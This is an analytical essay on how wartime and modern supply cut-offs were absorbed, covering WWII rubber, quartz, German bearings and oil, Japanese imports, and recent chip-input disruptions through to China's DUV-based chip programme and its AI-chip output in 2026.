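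Time is a bigger problem. At the 1941 pace, when imports exceeded consumption by about 242,000 tons, an extra 1.34 million tons would have taken five and a half years to build up. The government would have had to start in the mid-1930s or use more ships to import rubber much faster. Natural rubber also keeps for only three to five years, although manufacturers could have used the oldest first. A stockpile of that size would have matched the length of the war only by luck, while factories could keep producing until it ended. Field's figures are good evidence that a larger reserve would have been worth its cost, but weaker evidence that a reserve could have replaced the whole programme.

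His second counterfactual concerns guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. In 1910, wild Mexican guayule supplied 19% of the rubber in American goods. Eisenhower's 1930 report proposed that the government subsidise 400,000 acres of it in the United States. Field supposes that farmers had planted a quarter of this area each year from 1935. The shrub takes four years to mature, so from 1939 they could have harvested 71,400 tons a year, and six harvests would have replaced about a third of the synthetic rubber. The estimate assumes steady yields and a government willing to subsidise rubber when the world price was very low. Congress did fund guayule in March 1942, but the plants could not mature in time, and farmers ploughed most of them under to grow more profitable crops.

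The third counterfactual is an invasion of France in 1943, a year early. American rubber consumption rose by 222,258 tons between 1943 and 1944, and Field takes this as a rough measure of what the invasion needed. The entire stock of natural rubber at the end of 1943 would have covered all but about 82,700 tons of that increase. But some of the increase may have gone to other uses, and the Allies also lacked landing craft, so the calculation cannot show that a shortage of rubber alone ruled out an earlier invasion.

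### Whether the programme succeeded

Popular histories often call synthetic rubber a wartime miracle. Field objects that historians such as Maury Klein treat it as the obvious best response and pay too little attention to its flaws and the alternatives. In November 1945, the War Production Board official in charge of rubber claimed that no military operation had been delayed for lack of rubber equipment. Field disputes this, noting that in 1944 the army stripped tyres from vehicles at home and sent the tyres to Europe. Both could be right, since stripping tyres from less important vehicles could prevent a delay.

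Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepts that the synthetic rubber programme may not have been a miracle. His own father made the first American synthetic tyre in 1934, from a different material, and Rockoff suspects that the newspaper coverage encouraged people to think the country could easily cope with a shortage. He finds Field's account encouraging in one respect, because if hard work and a lot of money converted industry to wartime production, another government could do something similar.

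The synthetic rubber programme looks better when compared with the options left in 1942 than with those available in 1939. In September 1942 a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch warned that the war effort and the economy would collapse without a large new supply of rubber. By then it was too late to build a stockpile or grow guayule. The synthetic rubber factories helped to prevent the collapse, although in 1943 they delivered less than half of the 400,000 tons the committee had planned. Compared with what the government could have done in 1939, the programme was late and expensive.

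### Brazilian quartz

Military radios needed quartz crystals. A thin plate of quartz vibrates at a steady frequency in an electric circuit, which keeps a transmitter and receiver on the same channel. Nearly all quartz of the required quality came from Brazil. American firms made about 100,000 crystal units in 1939 and an estimated 30 million between 1941 and 1945, according to *A History of the Quartz Crystal Industry in the USA* (1981) by Bottom, who worked on the programme.

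Brazil remained friendly throughout the war, but demand for its quartz surged and the sea route was dangerous. At the pre-war yield of 20–30 plates per kilogram, making 30 million crystal units would have taken at least a million kilograms of quartz, more than 17 times what the United States imported in 1940. Only about a tenth of those imports were good enough for radios.

Attempts to get more quartz out of Brazil mostly failed. American buyers doubled the price they paid, but the independent diggers worked only until they could afford supplies, so they dug less. A ship carrying earth-moving machinery sank on the way. A second arrived, but the mining areas had too few roads and too little fuel for the machines to be useful. After a German submarine sank a ship loaded with quartz, the Americans flew the stones out in cargo planes at $2 a pound.

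Engineers had more success in using less quartz. Cutters had to slice each crystal at a precise angle, which before the war they found from the crystal's natural faces, so they could not use broken or worn stones. X-ray machines, which reached most factories by early 1943, let them find the angle without the faces. Manufacturers also made the plates smaller and learned to process stones under 200 grams, which they had previously considered uneconomic. By the middle of 1943 they were making enough units to meet demand, although Bottom says the industry lived from hand to mouth for the whole war.

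The army never got a second source for the FT-241, a crystal used in tank and artillery radios. Western Electric made more than 10 million of them at one plant in Chicago. The army also paid a company in Newark to make them. That company had plenty of money, a supply of scarce quartz and the benefit of Western Electric's experience, but it had not produced any by the end of the war. Both firms were in the United States, so neither trade barriers nor distance explains the failure. Bottom says only that the technology was beyond most of the small firms that made simpler crystals.

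### German ball bearings and oil

In 1943 the American air force tried to create a shortage in Germany of ball bearings, which almost every military vehicle and machine contained. About half of Germany's bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. American bombers attacked the town on August 17 and cut its September output of bearings to 35% of the earlier level, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official study of the air war. They did severe damage again on October 14 but lost 62 of 228 aircraft, and they did not return for four months.

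During the pause, a German official with unlimited priority for workers and materials spread production over more sites. The bombs had damaged buildings much more than machine tools, which made repairs quicker. Manufacturers drew on large stocks, and designers switched to other types of bearing where they could. Olson noted that many machines had never needed ball bearings, because plain bearings worked just as well. By the autumn of 1944 bearing production was back to its old level, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

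This is the standard example of successful substitution, but the attackers never cut off the whole supply, and they gave Germany time to recover. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, said after the war that continuous attacks would have critically weakened arms production.

Continuous bombing nearly stopped Germany's synthetic fuel production in 1944. The synthetic plants, which turned coal into fuel, were the only source of German aviation petrol. They produced an average of 316,000 tons of fuel a month when the main attacks began in May, but only 17,000 tons in September. Repair crews got Leuna, the largest plant, partly working again within about ten days of the first raid, but bombers hit it 22 times. It averaged 9% of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. Fuel stocks lasted about six months. In December the German army attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel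 and counted on capturing some from the Allies.

The damage also spread to industries that depended on the oil plants. Germany's largest synthetic rubber plant stopped production because it relied on hydrogen from the oil plant at Leuna. By the end of 1944, German output of synthetic rubber had fallen to about a sixth of its peak, although the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no sign that the army had run short of rubber before the war ended.

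The economic historian Mark Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, explains why such effects can take years to appear. A government under attack shifts the losses to civilians for as long as it can. British investigators compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7% behind that of the other towns, but war production fell only 6% behind. Once stocks are used up and no civilian uses are left to cut, weapons production can fall suddenly. The same investigators attributed the final collapse mainly to the bombing of railways, which stopped factories from sharing their remaining stocks, but they had only ten months of data from a period when much else was also going wrong.

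### Japanese oil and bauxite

Japan depended on imported fuel, and the United States restricted Japan's oil supply in 1940 and 1941. In Harrison's account, Japan's leaders thought they could either give up their ambitions in China or face slow defeat. They rejected both and went to war for the British, French and Dutch colonies in South-East Asia.

Japan captured the resources it wanted. The Dutch East Indies had large oilfields, and the conquered territories also supplied bauxite for the aluminium in Japanese aircraft. But the oil and ore had to cross thousands of kilometres of sea. American submarines, and later aircraft and mines, sank most of Japan's merchant fleet, including its tankers. Imports of both dwindled in 1944 and had almost stopped by the spring of 1945.

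Japanese engineers made fuel from pine roots and tried to extract alumina from poorer materials than bauxite, but neither substitute came close to replacing the imports. The navy saved fuel by cutting pilot training, which made its remaining aircraft less effective. Japan had too few ships to bring home the inputs it controlled, and it could not build new ones as fast as the Americans sank them.

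### What decided each outcome

Olson's argument holds up fairly well within the limits he set. It fits German ball bearings best, because the loss was partial and many uses were inessential. It also fits quartz, though the savings came mostly from better use of each stone. It fits rubber only in part. American civilians could drive less, but nothing could replace natural rubber in aircraft tyres, and the last few per cent of supply came from allies and other friendly countries. Japan met neither of his conditions, since it was much poorer than the United States and lost almost everything.

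| Case | Stocks | Alternative designs | Other suppliers | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rubber | Less than ten months' use | Synthetic, but only in blends for most products | Ceylon, with small amounts from Latin America and Liberia | About two years, bought by stocks and rationing |
| American quartz | Very small | Smaller plates, cut from poorer stones | Few outside Brazil, which stayed open by air | Most of the gains came by the end of 1943 |
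| German ball bearings | Large | Plain and other bearings | Plants elsewhere made about half the output | Four months without another raid on Schweinfurt |
| Japanese oil and bauxite | Used up during the war | Pine-root fuel and poorer ores, in small amounts | None that ships could reach safely | Sinkings continued until the surrender |

Stocks never solved a shortage by themselves, but they determined how long engineers had to find a better solution. The American rubber reserve lasted just long enough for the plants that made synthetic rubber from alcohol to open. German fuel stocks also gave engineers time, about six months, but bombers kept attacking the plants that were supposed to refill them.

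The successful replacements all used technology that somebody had already mastered. Plain bearings were older than ball bearings, German factories were making Buna-S before the war, and scientists had been using X-rays to study crystals for decades. Engineers had to adapt a known method and quickly expand its use, which took between a few months and two years. None of these cases required a country to invent a replacement for a technology that only foreigners understood.

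## What happened when chip inputs were cut off

Chip makers have lost important inputs several times since 2011, and their output has usually held up better than early reports predicted. Each loss is a kind of natural experiment, because the causes, such as earthquakes and diplomatic disputes, do not depend on how well the chip industry is doing. The effect on chip output is the hardest to measure, because output also changes with demand.

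### Silicon wafers after the 2011 earthquake

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan stopped a plant in Shirakawa where Shin-Etsu made about 20% of the world's 300-millimetre silicon wafers, the size that advanced fabs use. The plant took more than a day to draw each crystal out of molten silicon, and the shaking ruined the crystals in progress. MIT Press' *A Quake Breaks a Supply Chain* (2020), a book chapter about Intel's response, dates the plant's partial restart to April 28 and its return to full production to July 1. CHEManager's *Shin-Etsu Aims To Lift Output At Quake-Hit Plant By Late June* (2011) dates the partial restart to April 20. The earthquake also damaged factories at MEMC, another wafer maker. Together, the two companies' damaged sites made 25% of the world's wafers, according to the trade association SEMI.

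In early April, analysts thought the world had enough 300-millimetre wafers to last through May, and one did not expect the Shirakawa plant to recover fully until October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw* (2011). The plant recovered fully three months earlier than that. Even if it had made nothing until July 1, the world would have lost only about 6% of a year's supply. Shin-Etsu also shipped wafers from stock and made more use of its other plants, according to Evertiq (2011).

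Worldwide shipments of wafers of all sizes fell about 3%, from 9,370 million square inches in 2010 to 9,043 million in 2011, according to SEMI. SEMI blamed the fall on economic uncertainty in the second half of 2011, by which time Shirakawa was running again. Chip makers had record revenues that year, according to EDACafe's *Semiconductor industry posts record-breaking revenues in 2011, says SIA* (2012).

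Intel had no fabs in Japan but bought many materials there. Within four days it knew that its tier 1 suppliers had lost a few days' work at worst. Tier 2 suppliers also had only minor problems, but those in tier 3 and beyond had more serious ones. Intel checked 365 materials and found 60 suppliers in difficulty. Many were the only makers of a specialised chemical, and some made it at the only plant in the world that could.

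Other wafer makers had too little spare capacity to replace Shirakawa, so Intel bought up stocks wherever it could find them and made them last. Its engineers diluted one important chemical and used the weaker mixture for eight weeks. Others found a way to clean and reuse test wafers that would normally have been scrapped. Intel also helped its tier 3 suppliers use less of what they bought from tier 4. According to MIT Press, no Intel fab had to stop.

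Intel's contracts often allowed it to have another company make a supplier's proprietary material. This right was of limited use, because setting up production elsewhere would often have taken longer than the original supplier needed to recover. Intel could wait for repairs, but after a permanent cut-off it would have had to set up production elsewhere and accept the longer delay.

Companies with less bargaining power may have fared worse, and losses at small firms may not be visible in world totals. One analyst expected Shin-Etsu to supply its largest customers, including Toshiba and TSMC, first. Grace Semiconductor, a small chip maker in Shanghai that bought two-thirds of its wafers from Japan, could only assure its clients that it would deliver.

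Fabs inside the earthquake zone took longer to recover than the wafer plant. In June, the Japanese chip maker Renesas (2011) expected its Naka fab to be supplying as much as before by the end of September, more than six months after the earthquake. Car makers suffered within weeks. Hitachi made more than half of the world's supply of one type of air-flow sensor, which sold for about $90. Peugeot-Citroën normally kept ten days' stock of the sensor. When deliveries slowed, Peugeot-Citroën and General Motors cut production.

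Chip suppliers all relied on electricity, and power cuts caused the great majority of the disruption to chip supply chains, according to Circuits Assembly, a trade magazine. Intel and several Japanese companies persuaded the Japanese government to exempt key suppliers from the rolling blackouts. An American company could get such help because Japan was friendly and wanted the plants running as much as Intel did.

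### How a supplier's losses spread

The same earthquake let economists measure how far losses spread along supply chains. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of which firms trade with each other, covering about half of Japanese firms. They compared sales growth at firms that had trading partners in the disaster area and at firms further away in the network.

| Link to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth over the next year (percentage points) |
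|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier | 3.1 |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Given their size, their own slowdown alone would be expected to reduce Japan's growth by about 0.1 percentage points. Using a model of the whole network, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced growth by 0.47 points. When they removed the links between firms inside and outside the disaster area from the model, the estimate fell to 0.21 points, so more than half of the damage depended on those links.

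Some suppliers matter much more than others. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied thirty years of American natural disasters. They could match suppliers with customers because companies listed in the United States must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. When a disaster struck the county where a supplier had its headquarters, its customers' sales growth fell by 2–3 percentage points, even though these suppliers provided only a small share of what their customers bought.

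Nearly all of this effect came from suppliers of specific inputs, which customers could not easily buy elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat identified these suppliers in three ways: by whether their goods were standardised enough to trade on an exchange or at published prices, by their research spending and by their patents. A customer that lacked one specific part also bought less from its other suppliers, as a factory would if its elasticity of substitution between inputs were near zero. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for every dollar of sales their suppliers lost.

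The two studies disagree about how easily firms can substitute one input for another. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that Japanese firms could replace one supplier's input with another's fairly well, with an elasticity slightly above 1. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results fit a model in which inputs are strong complements, so they are hard to replace. Different samples may explain some of the disagreement, since the Japanese records cover almost every kind of firm, while the American ones cover listed suppliers with at least one very large customer. The specialised chemicals that worried Intel in 2011 resemble the specific inputs in the American study, so economy-wide averages probably understate the damage from a long interruption in their supply.

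### Japan's controls on sales to South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each sale of three chemicals to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (which goes into displays). Japan said that South Korea had failed to prevent the resale of sensitive goods. News reports linked the decision to South Korean court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War.

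South Korea looked very exposed. In the first five months of 2019 it bought 94% of its fluorinated polyimide, 92% of its photoresist and 44% of its etching gas from Japan, according to The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history*. The three materials together cost only $144 million, while chips made up about a fifth of the country's exports. A licence could take three months, but South Korean companies usually held enough stock for only one or two, according to AnandTech's *Supply of DRAM, NAND & Displays Could Be Disrupted*, which warned of production cuts if the companies could not find other suppliers.

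Of the three chemicals, only hydrogen fluoride showed a clear fall in exports from Japan to South Korea. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of similar products and its sales to other countries. They estimate that the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports by 96.8% in the first three months, and exports were still unusually low in 2021. They found no such fall for the other two chemicals.

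The photoresist result is less reassuring than it seems, because Japan restricted only photoresist for EUV lithography. That kind made up less than 1% of its trade category by weight, so even a complete stop might hardly have shown in the figures. Three Japanese firms controlled about 90% of the EUV photoresist market, according to The Japan Times (2019). But South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in value, mostly because the price per kilogram rose, which suggests that South Korean firms had begun to buy the expensive EUV kind there.

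Samsung's new supplier in Belgium was reportedly a joint venture between the research institute IMEC and JSR, one of the three Japanese firms. Samsung had found a way around the Japanese licensing office, but it still depended on Japanese know-how. The Belgian plant would not have helped if JSR had stopped supplying Samsung from all its locations.

South Korean companies bought more hydrogen fluoride from Taiwan and the United States and turned to producers at home. That August, the South Korean chemical company Soulbrain said it could not completely replace the Japanese product but would cover the shortfall within the year, according to Aju News' *Material company Soulbrain confident of localization with government support*. It needed the time partly because chip makers had to test its product. ETNews, a South Korean technology newspaper, expected Samsung and SK Hynix to begin using it at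 full scale at the end of November, almost five months after the controls began. Stocks of one or two months could not have lasted that long without imports.

Some of those imports may also have been Japanese. In an earlier version of their paper, Makioka and Zhang (2023) found that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 94.6% after the controls. South Korea's imports of the chemical from the United States rose too. These increases are consistent with traders rerouting Japanese hydrogen fluoride through the United States, but they don't prove it.

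The effect on chip production is unclear. South Korea's chip exports fell in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory was weak worldwide. The country's imports of chip-making equipment from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97% in the third quarter. Makioka and Zhang suggest that chip makers delayed buying machines because they were unsure they could get the chemicals to run them. If so, the threat to the supply of a consumable delayed growth without stopping existing production. But fabs buy expensive machines in irregular batches, so one quarter's figures are weak evidence. In December Japan partly relaxed the photoresist rules by allowing three-year licences, according to Shilov's *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (2019).

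### Ukrainian neon and American quartz

Older lithography machines still print most layers of an advanced chip, and their ultraviolet lasers run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped production at two Ukrainian firms, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, which together purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, according to estimates at the time. Neon prices rose to several times their earlier level, but the large chip makers kept their fabs running.

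The industry had some warning, because neon prices had also jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and laser makers had responded by designing machines that used less neon. In 2022, chip makers had stocks to draw on, and neon producers in China and South Korea expanded. Air everywhere contains neon, and large steelworks already separate air to get oxygen, so new suppliers mainly needed equipment to collect and purify the neon.

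In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Two companies there, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine most of the world's very pure quartz for crucibles, the pots in which wafer makers melt silicon. Supply was more concentrated than for neon, and a substitute would have been harder to find. But Sibelco restarted about two weeks after the storm, and stocks further along the supply chain covered the gap. The storm therefore tested how quickly the mines could reopen, but not how well wafer makers could manage without them.

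### China's mineral controls

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. Gallium prices outside China rose sharply, according to Akimitsu. American chip makers could still buy from other countries, which held stocks and could resell Chinese material despite the ban. They could afford the higher prices because these metals account for so little of a chip's cost.

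High prices did not quickly bring in new producers. By Akimitsu's figures, the concentration score for gallium rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025, equivalent to a rise in China's share from about 97% to 99%. An investor who equips a Western refinery to recover gallium risks losing the money if China lifts its controls and prices fall. In November 2025, China suspended the ban on sales to the United States for a year.

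In April 2025 China also began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. This affected car makers first, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week. In October China announced wider rules, including case-by-case review of exports of rare earths for making advanced chips, but it suspended them a few weeks later in a trade truce with the United States. Chip makers therefore never worked under the rules aimed at them for long.

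### Nexperia and the last stage of production

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes billions of simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, that cost a few cents each. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of its major decisions, citing concerns that technology and production could leave Europe. China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. The company makes many of its wafers in Europe but had been sending most of them to Dongguan for packaging, so it could no longer deliver the finished chips even though it still had the wafers.

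Before the end of October, Honda had stopped a car factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. China began to grant exemptions in early November. Other companies make similar chips, but car makers have to test and approve each replacement, and they did not have enough stock to last until then. The cut-off stopped factories within weeks, although it involved some of the least advanced chips on the market.

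### Helium in 2026

The loss of Qatari helium has lasted longer than most of these cases. In November, eight months after drones hit the Qatari plant, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30% of the world's supply had been cut off since the start of the Iran war. Other non-reactive gases exist but would cost far more.

Taiwan was the most exposed of the large buyers. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that the country's chip makers got nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. If the same share applied to helium alone, a fab with one month's stock and no new supplier would have run out in about five weeks.

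Taiwan found a new supplier in the United States, which by July was its largest source of noble gases, including helium. The same was true of South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Also in July, China temporarily banned helium exports, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last. Relying on American helium has its own risk, according to the title of another article by Wang (2026), *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. In October the American government classed helium as a critical material because chip makers need it, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026).

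Production of leading-edge chips seems to have continued. TSMC's advanced packaging lines were fully booked in August, five months into the cut-off, which would be odd if its fabs had been short of dies to send them. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show whether production continued at fabs that make cheaper chips and can less easily outbid others for gas.

A helium embargo would pose little threat to the United States, because it is now the main alternative supplier to Qatar. Taiwan would be in serious trouble if it lost American helium as well as Qatari helium.

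### Shortages without a cut-off

The shortages of HBM and advanced packaging that have limited AI accelerators since 2023 arose because demand grew faster than supply. Nobody stopped supplying either product, and manufacturers were selling more than before. Counting these shortages as cut-offs would make the supply chain look more fragile than it is.

The AI boom shortages are still informative about a surge, in one respect more than the cut-offs are. After a cut-off, chip makers tried to keep production at its usual level, and mostly succeeded. In the AI boom they have tried to multiply production, with plenty of money and full access to allied suppliers, but after three years they still cannot meet demand. Stocks and careful use of inputs can protect existing output for a few months, but they add almost nothing to a programme that needs several times as much of an input every year.

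### Why output held up

| Input lost | Scale of the loss | How long it lasted | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese wafers, 2011 | 20–25% of world supply | Under four months at the largest plant | Stocks, other plants, reuse |
| Hydrogen fluoride for South Korea, 2019 | Almost all imports from Japan | More than a year | Taiwan, the United States, South Korean producers |
| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade supply | Longer than most stocks | Stocks, Chinese and South Korean producers |
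| Spruce Pine quartz, 2024 | Most of world supply | About two weeks | Stocks |
| Qatari helium, 2026 | About 30% of world supply | At least eight months | Mainly American helium in East Asia |

Large supply losses did little harm when they were brief, as at Spruce Pine. In the longer cases, chip makers turned to producers in other countries, and stocks gave them time to arrange deliveries and test the new material. Recycling and dilution helped a little. Every long cut-off in the table involved a substance that producers in several countries already knew how to make or extract, so replacing it mostly meant producing enough of it at the required purity.

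A country cut off from all allied inputs would lose the original supplier and the replacements together. Under such a cut-off, South Korea could not have turned to Taiwan or Belgium in 2019, and Taiwan could not have turned to the United States in 2026. Adding up the effects of separate cut-offs therefore cannot predict the effect of losing all allied inputs at once.

Engineers' time would also become scarce. In 2011 Intel tested replacement materials ahead of others, which worked because only some of its 365 materials were at risk. If most of them had needed replacing at once, most of the replacements would still have had to wait. A fault is also harder to trace when engineers have changed several materials in the same process, because any of the changes could have caused it.

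All these cases concern materials or finished chips. No fab lost its lithography machines, its spare parts or the foreign engineers who service its equipment, which are much harder to replace than a gas or an acid. The closest test of such a loss is China's experience since the United States and its allies began to restrict the equipment it can buy.

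## National chip programmes in China and the United States

No fab in China has an EUV machine. SMIC, the country's largest contract chip maker, ordered one from ASML, but the Dutch government has withheld the export licence since 2019. China has spent heavily on advanced chips anyway, so it is the closest test of what a country can do without the leading foreign tools. The United States can buy every machine its allies sell, and it is paying American and foreign companies to use them domestically.

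### What the controls deny China

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of powerful AI chips, advanced design software and the machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan followed with their own controls, as ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) recounts. The American rules also stopped US citizens from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, so Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA withdrew engineers from some customers in China. In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

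China kept the machines it already had and could still buy many others. Its fabs print chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a much longer wavelength than EUV. Most of their production lines use machines from ASML or the Japanese firm Nikon, according to a supply chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, even though the Dutch government already required licences for the better DUV models.

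The controls are loosest in packaging. Epoch AI finds that most of the machines used to align, bond and polish the layers of stacked chips are unrestricted. The main exceptions are machines that deposit the metal in the vertical wires between layers. The Dutch firm Besi, which leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter.

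The Chinese government has paid for much of the growth of China's chip industry. In 2024 it set up the third round of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

### Printing fine lines with older machines

The finest line that a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives the standard formula:

CD = k₁ λ / NA

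The smallest feature a machine can print has a width of k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how much light the lens collects, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Each line needs a gap of the same width beside it, so the pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, cannot be less than about 71 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, has a minimum pitch of about 20 nanometres.

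SMIC's newest process, N+3, has wires with a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, according to a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip reported in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). That is less than half of 71 nanometres, the smallest pitch that one DUV exposure can print, so doubling the number of lines from each exposure would not be enough.

Chip makers get past the limit by building up a layer's pattern in several rounds, called multi-patterning. In the simplest version, they print every second line, etch it, and then print the missing lines in the gaps. The second exposure has to land within a few nanometres of the right place. Another version avoids the need to align a second exposure to form the lines. Engineers print a line, coat both its sides with a thin film and remove the original, which leaves two thinner lines. Doing this twice gives four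 lines. SemiAnalysis calls this quadrupling the furthest that chip makers can economically stretch a generation of DUV machines.

The extra rounds of patterning take up machine time. Suppose a layer needs one DUV exposure for its lines and two more to cut them to length, where an EUV machine would need only one exposure in total. Each DUV machine then finishes a third as many of these layers per day as it would if each needed a single exposure, and every wafer needs more coating, etching and measuring. This further limits output in a country that is already short of lithography machines.

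Each round can also add defects. Tom's Hardware explains that errors in the transistor layers degrade a chip gradually, whereas in the wiring layers the share of working chips can collapse suddenly once the misalignments add up to more than the design allows. The damage is worst for large dies, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of dies work on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If defects are equally dense everywhere, the share for a die of area A is 0.7 to the power A/137:

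| Die | Area (mm²) | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, Huawei's AI chip for 2026 | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, its AI chip for 2025 | about 665 | 18% |
| Close to the largest possible die | 800 | 12% |

Both Ascend models contain two logic dies. Huawei made the dies smaller in the 950, and Epoch AI suggests it did so because it expected to get more of them from SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. On these assumptions, the change doubles the share of dies that work but reduces each chip's computing power.

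In March 2026, the analysis firm TechInsights forecast in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre chips. Huawei has since put AI chips made on N+3 into service. The forecast was probably right about very large dies, which Huawei avoided.

SMIC's N+3 process is good for a DUV process but well behind the leading edge. Its wires are more closely spaced than those of Intel's 18A process, which have a 36-nanometre pitch, but its transistor density is 38% lower, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Epoch AI puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also found it clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder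 of SMIC, argues that the performance of the whole system matters more than labels such as "5-nanometre". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that experts doubt further progress along this route would be economically worthwhile.

### China's own machines

In July 2026 Shanghai Aishengna delivered the first five Chinese-made immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Chip makers are testing them on 28-nanometre production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Multi-patterning, which splits a layer's pattern across several exposures, could let such machines print still finer lines, but only if they align each exposure precisely enough. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that a state-backed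 body merged several companies' teams for the project and that Huawei helps to coordinate it. The American government spread wartime work across rival firms in a similar way, though it started from machines that already worked.

In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) puts China's output of lithography machines so far at five a year, compared with 130 from ASML. Chinese toolmakers do better in etching and deposition, where James notes that they outsell KLA. However, KLA mainly makes inspection equipment, so a comparison with Applied Materials and Lam Research would be a harder test.

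China is further from making chips with its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light. The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to James. Hiring such engineers is a way to obtain know-how that drawings do not contain, and a more complete cut-off might prevent it.

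In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source with a power of 15 watts. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, the company claims that 90% of the light source's components are Chinese, and mass production is three to five years away. By the estimate quoted earlier, about 200 watts have to enter the optics of ASML's machines, some 13 times as much. A complete machine would also need mirrors like those from Zeiss.

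Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that specialists in South Korea doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks Beijing may be publicising prototypes to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He adds that he has yet to hear of anyone using a DUV machine that China announced some years ago in mass production. ASML's chief executive has said China is 10 to 15 years behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*.

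### How many AI chips China makes, and from whose parts

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which summarises a longer study by Epoch AI. The study estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips with the combined power of 23 million H100s.

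Huawei's total mixes Chinese and foreign parts. Epoch AI separates Huawei's chips by the memory they contain. The last column below shows each number multiplied by the chip's rated performance, about 0.5 H100-equivalents for the 950 and 0.76 for the 910C.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
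| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Only the 240,000 chips in the third row combine Chinese logic with Chinese HBM. They provide at most 57% of this compute and amount to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output, but the company that makes their logic dies has relied on ASML's machines.

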